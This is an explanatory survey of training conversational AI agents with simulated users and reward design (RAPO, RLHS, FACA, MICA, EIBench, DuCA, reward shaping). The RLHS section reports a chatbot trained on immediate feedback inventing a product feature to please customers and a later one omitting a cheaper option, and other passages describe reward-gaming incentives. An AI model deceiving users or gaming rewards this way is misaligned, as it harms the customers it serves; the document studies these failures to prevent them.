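Ye and colleagues tested the trained policy on EmoHarbor, in which GPT-4o plays users based on 100 profiles and then rates the policy from 1 to 5 on each of ten aspects. They compared RAPO with two methods that use a rubric instead of user reactions. One is ordinary GRPO, and the other ranks the candidates together, as RAPO does.

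| Model | Untrained | GRPO with rubric | Joint ranking with rubric | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.99 | 2.59 | 3.03 | 3.04 |

RAPO scored highest with all three models, but the comparison with GRPO exaggerates its benefit. With Llama-3, RAPO beat GRPO by 0.45 points, mostly because training with GRPO had lowered the model's score by 0.40. RAPO scored only 0.05 points above the untrained model and 0.01 above joint ranking with a rubric. The score for mood improvement, which is closest to what RAPO is supposed to achieve, rose only slightly with training, from 1.21 to 1.26 with Qwen-2.5, from 1.62 to 1.73 with Qwen-3, and from 2.00 to 2.05 with Llama-3.

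A further experiment with Qwen-2.5 replaced the user reactions with a rubric and kept the rest of RAPO. The overall score fell from 2.27 to 2.18, but the mood score rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.28. Nearly all of the overall drop came from human-likeness, which fell from 2.90 to 2.46, and safety, which fell from 4.42 to 4.01. So the reactions may have helped, but apparently not by teaching the policy to improve the user's mood.

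In the social situations of SOTOPIA, how much the reactions helped depended on the partner and the difficulty. When the model talked to itself, reactions raised its average score for reaching its goal from 8.17 to 8.41 out of 10, but they didn't help on the hard situations (7.23 without, 7.19 with). With GPT-4o as the partner, reactions made almost no difference overall (8.18 without, 8.22 with) but raised the score on the hard situations from 6.64 to 6.94. Human raters preferred full RAPO to the version without reactions in 46% of 50 emotional-support comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses.

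RAPO is a hybrid of a consequence reward and a response-quality reward. DeepSeek-R1 reads and ranks everything, so the simulated reaction alone doesn't set the score. It is prompted to judge from the user's point of view, but also to deduct points for generic sympathy, repetition, poor logic and excessive length. A reply that delights the simulated user can still come last. This helps keep the policy from learning some bad lessons, but makes it hard to know how much it learned from the reactions and how much from the writing rules. Ye and colleagues did not test other simulated users because training was too expensive.

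Simulated reactions can be useful without contributing to the reward. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user would respond, and revises the draft before sending it. After the conversation, the simulated user writes how it would have responded to each discarded draft, and the assistant is trained to predict those responses. This teaches the assistant to anticipate objections without rewarding predictions that are pleasant but wrong.

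### The simulated user's private rating

People don't always say what they think of a reply. A user who gets a useless answer may just rephrase the question, and one who gets an excellent answer may go straight on to the next request. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, therefore fine-tuned simulated users that write down a hidden opinion before each message. The opinion has five parts:

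- a thought in the first person about the reply;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions;
- the type of reaction, which is criticism, praise or neither;
- a summary of any criticism or praise in two to five words.

In one of their examples, a user struggles to build a browser extension. After a misguided answer, the hidden rating is 2, and the user writes only "try something different". When the assistant later gives useful formatting instructions, the rating rises to 5, but the user doesn't thank it and asks for an example file. A reward based on the wording of that message would not have reflected the assistant's success.

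The simulated users learned from almost 130,000 conversations in WildChat. These contain what people wrote but not what they thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation and guessed the user's opinions. It classified 14% of the users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and 85% as neither, so for most turns it had little visible evidence to base its guess on.

Naous and colleagues also compared the simulators' ratings with those of real people in 909 conversations about mathematics or writing. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40 for the three sizes of fine-tuned simulator, and between 0.24 and 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. Fine-tuning helped the smallest model most, but a correlation of 0.4 is low enough that a policy could raise the simulator's ratings considerably without raising people's.

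In training, the ratings still worked about as well as a judge. The assistant was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested on WildBench, which has a checklist for each request.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied | Compute (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.1 |
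| Fine-tuned without ratings | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.5 |

All five training runs ended within 1.7 percentage points of one another, so the main benefit of having the simulated user rate the conversation is that the developer no longer needs the 14-billion-parameter judge. The simulator already processes the conversation to play the user. Training with a smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, barely improved the assistant. Even the prompted simulator's ratings were good enough to train on, although they correlated more weakly with people's opinions. WildBench measures how well a reply satisfies a request, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant left users more satisfied.

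It's debatable whether a private rating is a consequence. The simulated user produces it before writing a message, from the same conversation that a judge would read, so it is close to the score a judge would give from the user's point of view. It counts as a consequence only to the extent that the simulator has learned how users react. Naous and colleagues also restricted the hidden thoughts to what a user could plausibly notice. This is realistic, but a user who can't recognise bad legal advice will rate it highly in private too.

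### Rewarding a completed task

Sometimes a program can check the consequence. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. GPT-4o played customers who wanted, for instance, to change an order or a flight. The agent could talk to the customer and use tools to read and change a database. The reward was 1 if the agent completed the task according to the rules and 0 otherwise.

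Earlier methods for training models to use tools often gave partial rewards, such as for calling the right tool or using the right format. Zhao and colleagues argue for dropping these rewards. Without them, the agent can take any route through the conversation as long as the result is correct, and it can't earn reward for well-formed tool calls that achieve nothing.

| Qwen3-32B | Retail (TAU1-Bench) | Airline (TAU1-Bench) | Telecom (TAU2-Bench) |
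|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6% | 18.5% | 24.8% |
| After training on example conversations | 58.9% | 36.0% | 19.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 46.5% | 28.3% |

The large gains in retail and airline service were measured on the same benchmark that supplied the 165 training tasks. Telecom is a better test of general skill because reinforcement learning did not cover it. Training on example conversations had lowered the model's telecom score, and the final model recovered all of that loss but finished only 3.5 points above the original.

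All-or-nothing rewards are a problem if the agent rarely succeeds. As *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) points out, a small group of attempts may then contain no successes, which leaves the algorithm nothing to compare. Zhao and colleagues used eight attempts per task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). This is one reason to train on example conversations first. Without that stage, the final model scored 61.6% rather than 67.3% on the retail tasks in TAU2-Bench.

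A check by a program also covers only part of what the customer needs. In the original benchmark, an agent failed if it did not pass on required information, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement from the reward because it made it harder for the agent to learn to use its tools. Their agent could earn the full reward for updating the database correctly even if it left the customer's question unanswered. The remaining reward, based on the state of the database, is hard to dispute, but developers would need another signal to make sure that customers get their answers.

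### Feedback after the outcome is known

When users rate a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation, they don't yet know whether the product is any good. Their rating depends partly on how good they expect it to be, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people who judge unfinished work tend to imagine how it will continue, and may prefer one of two equally good pieces because they expect it to end better.

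Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collect the feedback later. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and its main experiment takes place in an online shop with three versions of a product. The chatbot can see the features of all three, but the customer has to ask. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios also wants to pay as little as possible. One round goes like this:

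1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the products or nothing.
2. A world model, which is a language model that predicts outcomes, reports whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares the service with that of another shop's chatbot, knowing how both purchases turned out.
4. The comparisons become training data for the chatbot.

In the version with immediate feedback, the customer makes the comparison without step 2. Training can use PPO with a reward model, or a method that learns directly from the pairs.

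The difference between the two kinds of feedback is easy to state. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution or not, and U(s) its value to the customer. Then

immediate rating ≈ Σ b(s) × U(s)

rating after the outcome ≈ Σ W(s) × U(s)

where b(s) is the probability that the customer gives to s after the conversation, and W(s) is the probability that the world model gives to it. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. A customer who thinks there is a 50% chance of 8K expects a value of 0. If the chatbot falsely assures them that the television has 8K, they may become 95% certain and expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, although the television hasn't changed. W doesn't move with the chatbot's claims if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the false claim no longer raises the reward.

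The argument doesn't require an accurate world model. If the model is wrong about televisions, the chatbot will learn something wrong, but it still gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues also show how the feedback improves as the customer sees more of what follows. If it covers N steps after the conversation, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the remaining error is at most

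γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and less than 0.05 for N = 50. It applies to outcomes the customer actually observes, so a bad prediction can add any amount of error.

Liang and colleagues measure the customer's actual benefit with a utility that is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one scenario, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Television A has 8K and costs $1,860, B costs $1,010 with no stated resolution, and C has 8K and costs $1,438. Buying A gives a utility of 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, B gives −1, and C gives 1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended B and invented an 8K resolution for it, while the one trained with hindsight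 recommended C.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B with PPO. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, and satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome predicted by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome predicted by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight made the average utility positive, even when the world model was the chatbot's own much weaker model. The chatbot no longer harmed customers on average, but a utility of 0.18 is still far from 1, so it was not a very good adviser.

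Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 people, using Llama-3-8B and chatbot answers prepared in advance. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Regret is the share of buyers who chose to return the product.

| Training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Utility | Regret |
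|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings, given at the end of the conversation, were nearly the same for both chatbots, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The study is the best evidence that training on simulated consequences can benefit people, but it covered only ten shopping scenarios with no real purchases, and the correct answer was a single product feature.

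The simulated customers were also unusually easy to validate. In a separate study with ten scenarios and 30 people for each, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of people in every scenario, and its purchases matched theirs in 95% of cases. The customers had concrete requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution, which leave little room for disagreement. A model would presumably be much worse at predicting how people feel about career advice.

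Training with hindsight also made the model slightly more reliable outside the shop. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. Some of the same researchers continued with the subject in *Machine Bullshit*, a paper on language models' disregard for truth.

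Seeing the outcome of one choice doesn't reveal what the others would have brought. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only A. The customer buys it, finds that the racks are adjustable and sees no reason to complain, but has paid $180 more than necessary. Training with hindsight still rewarded the chatbot for leaving out an alternative, even though it no longer rewarded false claims about the purchase. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the customer learns everything about all three products. This narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility, but few real customers ever get that much information.

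### Is a consequence the more direct signal?

Ye and colleagues argue that users' reactions are the most direct and reliable signal for emotional support. This is at least plausible for real users, but in training a language model predicts the reaction, and another model often has to interpret it. In RAPO, a mistake by either the simulated user or the reward model that interprets its reaction can change the ranking, whereas a judge of response quality makes only one uncertain judgment.

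Random mistakes are less serious than systematic ones because they average out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reply A would please a user 60% of the time and reply B 50% of the time. If the program simulates one reaction to each, B will look better in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of comparisons and A in 30%, with the rest tied. Over thousands of comparisons, the policy would still learn to prefer A.

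Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, trained agents for counselling and for persuading people to donate to charity, with a single reward for how the whole conversation ended. In their method, one language model reads a finished conversation and suggests a better line for the agent at some point in it, a second writes how the conversation would have continued, and a third scores the new ending. They found that language models that were only prompted to write the continuation systematically made people too agreeable, so the predicted endings were too good. They therefore fine-tuned the second model on real continuations, and trained an additional one on the worst-scoring quarter of the conversations to represent people who are hard to win over.

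With GRPO, a world model's errors do harm when they favour one kind of reply, but not when they raise every candidate's reward equally. In the food truck example, a world model that overestimates how well new businesses do might predict a financial outcome of 0.8 for the user who invests everything and 0.7 for the one who invests less. The advantage of the endorsement would then be +0.05 instead of −0.30, and the "later outcome" reward would train the same behaviour as the mood rewards.

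What the predictor can read also matters. The world model in RLHS can predict the consequences without reading the conversation, which is why exaggeration doesn't raise the reward. A simulated user has to read the policy's reply to react to it, so a persuasive or manipulative reply can influence the reaction directly. A consequence is therefore most trustworthy when something other than the user's opinion determines it, such as a database or the specifications of a television.

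Data on real outcomes would settle many of these doubts, but it is hard to collect. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to offer a mode that trains for long-term well-being, with signals such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. They point out that companies rarely find out whether a conversation changed what someone did. Follow-up takes time, the results are few and noisy, and it is difficult to tell which of many replies was responsible. They also cite evidence that people readily follow personal advice from AI systems without any improvement in their well-being. If that is right, a developer who saw that a user had acted on advice would still know little about whether it helped.

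A reward can also improve the other person's experience without measuring it. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients. The reward came from a judge that scored the transcript against a clinical rubric. In the evaluation, 32 psychiatrists played patients and talked to the original and trained models without knowing which was which. They reported that the trained model followed 82% of the items on a checklist for patient-centred communication, compared with 65% for the original. The gains included building rapport and expressing care. Independent psychiatrists who read the transcripts gave the trained model the higher score in 77% of 60 paired interviews.

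The trained model asked far more questions, with a median of 60 turns against 8, which may account for much of the difference. Schmidgall and colleagues also say that their study demonstrates skill at interviewing in a controlled setting and did not measure what happens to patients. Most of the consequence rewards above have the same limitation. RAPO, the private ratings and RLHS all base the reward on a model's account of what happens to the user, and only RLHS then tested with people whether this led to better decisions.

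## Turning several signals into one training update

A developer may want to reward good replies, a better user mood, a completed task and low costs, but the update needs a single advantage for each token the policy wrote. The developer therefore has to decide which turns deserve the reward (credit assignment) and how to weigh rewards that have different scales and sometimes conflict.

### A blunder and its repair

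Ordinary GRPO gives everything the policy writes in a conversation the same advantage. Suppose a policy is helping a customer change a flight, and the reward is 1 for a correct booking. In its second turn, the policy proposes the wrong date. The customer objects, the policy corrects the date, and the booking ends up right. If the advantage is +1, the wrong date and the correction both become more likely. In a failed conversation, an excellent opening question becomes less likely because of a mistake five turns later.

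These errors partly cancel out over many rollouts. If conversations with the wrong date succeed 60% of the time and those without it 80%, the wrong date will have a below-average advantage overall, and the policy will eventually learn to avoid it. But it takes many conversations to separate that difference from other variation, and groups in which all attempts at a task succeed or all fail contribute nothing. In the training logs of *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, such groups made up 39% of the total for an 8-billion-parameter agent and 31% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

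One remedy is to compare several replies at the same point in a conversation, but each reply leads to a different response from the user, so every branch needs a new set of comparisons at the next turn. With four replies at each of ten turns, the full tree has more than a million conversations (4¹⁰). PPO avoids the tree by training a network to predict the reward from any point, but the network's errors can accumulate over a long conversation. The methods below keep ordinary rollouts and use extra information in them.

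### Scoring turns and conversations separately

The UserRL gyms give rewards during the conversation, for instance when the policy discovers one of the user's travel preferences. Qian and colleagues compared two ways of turning these into a score for the whole conversation. One is the plain sum. The other, called reward-to-go, discounts later rewards:

score = Σₜ γ^(t−1) × rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at turn *t* and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 0.90 at turn 2 and 0.48 at turn 8. The plain sum counts both as 1, so only the discounted score favours early progress.

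They also considered four ways of giving credit to individual turns:

| Scheme | Value of a turn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Its own reward | A useful question often earns nothing directly |
| Equalised | The same for every turn, as in ordinary GRPO | Good and bad turns get equal credit |
| Reward-to-go | Its own reward plus discounted later ones | Turns just before a reward get the most credit, even if the key step came earlier |
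| Exponential mapping | Its own reward, rescaled from 0–1 to 0.5–1 | Insightful and irrelevant questions that earn nothing both get 0.5 |

Qian and colleagues left the naive scheme out of the main comparison because training with it quickly collapsed. These are the average scores of the others across all eight gyms:

| Credit for turns | Score for the conversation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
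| Equalised | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equalised | Reward-to-go | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Reward-to-go | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |

Discounting the conversation score raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Neither scheme that distinguished between turns did better than treating all turns alike. Those schemes used simple rules based on position and immediate reward, so better information about each turn might still help.

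### Credit from the user's changing state

A simulated user that updates its state after every reply provides this information without extra work. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 scenarios in which the policy comforts someone, refuses a demand, makes up for its own mistake or gets to know a stranger. The simulated user keeps one score for negative emotion and one for the relationship, both from 0 to 100.

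Each scenario defines a starting state, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure, which correspond to rewards of 0, 1 and −1. When the policy has to refuse a demand, for example, a good outcome is a calmer user who is still willing to talk, since full satisfaction would be unrealistic. The final state determines the reward for the conversation. The reward for a single turn is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. The training method combines them as follows:

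advantage of a turn = advantage of the conversation + α × (turn reward − average turn reward in that conversation)

Here is an invented conversation with an advantage of +1, using the paper's weight of α = 15. The average turn reward is 0.02.

| Turn | Turn reward | Minus the average | Times 15 | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens well | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Blunders | −0.10 | −0.12 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
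| Repairs the damage | +0.10 | +0.08 | +1.2 | +2.2 |

The blunder becomes less likely even though the conversation went well, and the average advantage is still +1. If we did not subtract the average, every turn would get an extra 0.3 (15 × 0.02), which would act as a reward for the whole conversation on top of the one for its outcome.

On a scale from −100 to 100, training raised the score of Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to 22.4. The score reached only 10.0 without the subtraction and −4.9 without turn rewards. Training also used a lower limit of 0.1 on the standard deviation in the GRPO formula, which stops tiny differences between near-identical attempts from producing large advantages. Without this limit, the score was 14.4. When another model played the user, the fully trained policy scored 16.6, so most of the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar simulator.

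A turn that lowers the user's mood can still be a good one. In the food truck example, the objection to the plan hurt the user at first but left them better off. This method lowers the credit for the objection and raises it for the friendlier turns that follow. The adjustments balance out over the conversation, but training may still make the objection less likely.

*MICA*, whose code uses the name MAPO, addresses this by also counting what happens later. Its simulated user needs cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, the same three kinds that CARE scores. The program treats these needs as coordinates, where zero means a need has been met. The reward for a turn is the reduction in the user's distance from the origin. For example, a user at (3, 4, 0) is 5 units away, and a reply that moves them to (3, 0, 0) earns 5 − 3 = 2. Basing the reward on the remaining distance worked less well,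 because a poor reply to an almost contented user could then score higher than an excellent reply to a desperate one.

MICA computes two advantages for each turn and averages them:

- The immediate advantage compares the turn's reward with those of all turns in the group of four rollouts.
- The long-term advantage adds up the rewards from this turn onwards, with a discount of 5% per turn, and compares the total with those of the other rollouts at the same turn number.

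Comparing by turn number is necessary because the remaining rewards depend on how far along the conversation is. The comparison is only approximate, since the fourth turn may be an apology in one rollout and advice in another.

All the methods below used the same distance rewards. REINFORCE++ is a related algorithm, tested both with one total reward per conversation and with a separate reward for each turn. The scores come from EMPA, the test that MICA's training environment is based on.

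| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, one total per conversation | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++, one total per conversation | 31.7 | 74.2 |
| REINFORCE++, separate turn rewards | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 84.2 |

For the smaller model, separate turn rewards accounted for most of the advantage over GRPO, and MICA's combination added a further 8 points. Replacing the judge during training changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. The gains were much smaller on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.5 to 55.8.

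### Credit from the user's next message

FACA, the method in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, scores the agent using the strategy that the simulated customer privately reports with each message, so it needs no numerical mood score. The score is +1 when the customer confirms something, ends the conversation or provides requested information. It is −1 when the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 when the reply is vague. The score applies to everything the agent did since the customer's previous message, including its use of tools.

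The program then compares the scores of different rollouts at the same turn number and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

advantage = advantage from the final result + λ × advantage from the customer's reaction

Suppose that four simulated customers react to the agent's second turn with +1, +1, +1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the turn that drew the objection has a reaction advantage of −1.73. If its rollout is one of two that eventually succeed, its advantage from the final result is +1. With the paper's λ of 0.5, the turn's combined advantage is 1 − 0.5 × 1.73 = +0.13. A later turn that repairs the mistake keeps the full +1 if all four customers react positively at that point, because the reaction advantage is then zero.

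The researchers trained a control with the same simulated customer, starting model, conversations and settings, but without the reaction term. They trained each version three times on airline and retail tasks and tested it on nine sets of tasks. FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter agent. It scored higher than the control in all three pairs of runs at both sizes.

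The gains were very uneven across task sets. For the larger agent, success on the two telecom sets rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. On the other seven sets, its average gain was only about 0.4 points, and success on one of the retail sets fell from 69.0% to 62.3%. The smaller agent gained about 2.7 points outside telecom.

The telecom result is impressive because training included no telecom tasks. Telecom customers change settings on their own phones and report whether the change worked, so their next message often contains direct evidence about the agent's last instruction. A retail customer usually can't see whether the agent updated the database correctly. FACA therefore seems most useful where users can observe the result of a turn.

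The extra term also makes advantages differ between turns, which might help in itself. To rule this out, the researchers tried altered reactions in single training runs of the smaller agent:

| Reaction used for credit | Average success | Telecom success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Correct | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomised | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

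Randomising the reactions removed the whole gain, and so did shifting them by one turn, so the benefit depended on matching each reaction to its turn. Reversing the reactions caused a large drop, which shows that this term can strongly influence the agent even though λ is only 0.5.

### The arithmetic of mood changes

Rewarding changes in the user's mood can go wrong in a simple way. Consider two conversations that both begin at a mood of 50 and end at 70:

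| Mood | Changes | Sum of all changes | Sum of rises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 60, 30, 70 | −30, +40, −30, +40 | 20 | 80 |
| 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | +5, +5, +5, +5 | 20 | 20 |

If the reward counts every change in mood, the intermediate moods cancel out, leaving 70 − 50 = 20 in both cases. If it counts only rises, the policy earns four times as much by upsetting the user twice and soothing them each time. A developer could accidentally create this incentive, for instance by setting negative turn rewards to zero or giving a bonus for thanks without a matching deduction for complaints.

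A well-known experiment from 1998 shows the same mistake. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe. Adding rewards that guide a learner towards a goal is called reward shaping. Their solution gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′*:

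F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor of the original task. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason becomes clear when the rewards of a whole conversation are added up. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

total with shaping = original total + γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

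where *T* is the number of steps. The policy has no influence on the first state. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the final state shrinks to zero, so shaping changes the total of every policy by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual steps in a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can increase its total by going round. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

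When γ is 1, the theorem requires that the conversation is certain to end and that its end state has a potential of zero. In the example, this adds a final change from 70 to 0, so both conversations get −50 in total, as does any other conversation that starts at 50. The mood rewards can still guide the policy during the conversation, but a higher final mood doesn't increase their total.

If the developer leaves out the final change, both conversations get +20, and the final mood becomes a goal in addition to the original task. The developer may want this. In RLVER, the final mood is the entire reward.

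MICA takes its turn rewards from this theory, with a small difference. It discounts later rewards by 5% per turn but leaves the discount factor out of the change in potential, so the intermediate states don't cancel completely and an early improvement is worth slightly more than a late one. It also has no separate task reward to which the theorem's guarantee could apply. FACA's reaction term is not potential-based, as its paper acknowledges. An objection followed by a confirmation doesn't necessarily add up to zero after the program compares each with the other rollouts. The researchers therefore limited λ to 0.5 so that the verified result would usually outweigh the reaction term.

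### Sums, products and minimum standards

Even if every turn gets the right credit, one reply can still score higher for quality and another for its consequences. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for its consequences, while reply B, perhaps a flattering answer that delights the user, scores 0.2 and 1.0.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 50% quality and 50% consequence | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
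| Sum, 40% quality and 60% consequence | 0.60 | 0.68 | B |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.20 | A |
| Minimum quality 0.5, then consequence | 0.40 | 0 | A |
| Minimum quality 0.1, then consequence | 0.40 | 1.00 | B |

With a weighted sum, the ranking flips when the weight of quality is 6/13, or about 46%, so a modest change in a weight the developer may have chosen by intuition reverses what the policy learns. A sum also allows a very good consequence to make up for almost any lack of quality. It is sensitive to scale too: if the consequence score ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, B would win easily with equal weights.

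Multiplying the scores ranks the two replies the same way on either scale and penalises a very low score on either measure. B would still win if the developer gave quality an exponent below about 0.38, with exponents that add up to 1. Multiplication is unsuitable for scores that can be negative, such as those on EIBench's scale from −1 to 1, because two failing scores of −0.5 would produce a reward of +0.25.

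A minimum standard, or floor, is the only one of these rules that can prevent a good consequence from compensating for unacceptable quality. It suits requirements such as never giving dangerous medical advice. Gul and colleagues, for example, cancelled their simulator's entire reward whenever it repeated itself word for word. The ranking still depends on where the developer sets the floor. A reply just below it gets nothing, while a nearly identical one just above it gets full credit. The policy also has no incentive to improve quality beyond the minimum. A high floor is impractical early in training, when every attempt in a group may fall short.

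RAPO has one model read the replies and reactions and rank them instead of using an explicit formula, but this hides the weight given to each signal in that model's judgment.

### A sales agent with two time scales

Rewards that vary a lot can also outweigh those that vary little. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, faced this problem with a sales agent at Meituan. The reward for the whole conversation depends on whether a judge thinks the customer wants to buy, with a penalty for violations such as false promises. Each reply also gets up to 1 point for being close to 30 tokens long, or −2 if it is repetitive and almost identical to a standard sales script.

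Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for the conversation advantages and 0.1 for the turn advantages. If the program adds them and then divides by the combined standard deviation, a typical difference between turns counts only a hundredth as much as a typical difference between conversations. The paper's method, DuCA, divides each by its own standard deviation before adding them, so both have the same influence. It uses PPO with separate predictions of future reward at the conversation and turn levels.

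| Training | Simulated customers who want to buy | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 22.2% | 59.1 | 35.9% |
| GRPO | 22.9% | 65.4 | 15.3% |
| DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 2.7% |
| DuCA, without separate scaling | 24.1% | 64.1 | 1.7% |
| DuCA, trained on single turns | 21.6% | 60.1 | 41.8% |

DuCA had the largest share of willing buyers, but another training method, GDPO, had a higher compliance score, at 68.5. Separate scaling explains little of the improvement in sales, and training on whole conversations mattered far more. Without separate scaling, the share of willing buyers fell by only 0.3 points, and the agent repeated itself even less. If sales rewards had been outweighing the turn rewards, the opposite should have happened. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues suggest that the turn rewards had instead diluted the sales reward and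 made the agent safe but rigid.

Separate scaling can exaggerate trivial differences. If nearly all replies have a length score between 0.98 and 1.00, dividing by the tiny standard deviation can give these differences as much influence as a sale. EIBench's lower limit on the standard deviation protects against this.

The results come entirely from simulated customers. Simulated and real conversion rates had a correlation of 0.97 across 50 combinations of product and customer type. This suggests the simulator can predict which combinations sell well, but it doesn't show that real customers would buy more from the new agent.

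### A service agent with a spending limit

Some goals are better expressed as a limit than as a weight. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained another Meituan agent to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food. The agent can offer a voucher, which is an easy way to please a customer, but the company wants it to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations. The reward for a turn is

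satisfaction at the end + quality of the turn − λ × (1 if the agent offers a voucher, otherwise 0)

The simulated customer provides the satisfaction score, and a judge checks each turn against a list of service principles. The program adds the three parts and then scales the sum, an order DuCA was designed to avoid.

The new feature is a penalty λ that changes during training. After each step, the program computes how far the current voucher rate is above or below 30%. It then adjusts λ according to this error, the sum of all errors so far and the change in the error since the previous step. Engineers call this a PID controller and also use it to keep ovens at a set temperature. The penalty rises when the agent gives away too many vouchers and falls when it gives away few, but never drops below zero.

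These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent on the harder set of customers:

| Version | Satisfaction (1–5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| No penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Adjusted penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The adjusted penalty brought the agent close to the limit without the developer having to guess λ. A simpler adjustment method ended with a voucher rate of 34.5%. Still, the full method slightly missed its target, and its voucher rate on the easier set of customers was 34.6%. Only the 14-billion-parameter agent stayed below 30% on both sets, with 27.5% and 28.7%.

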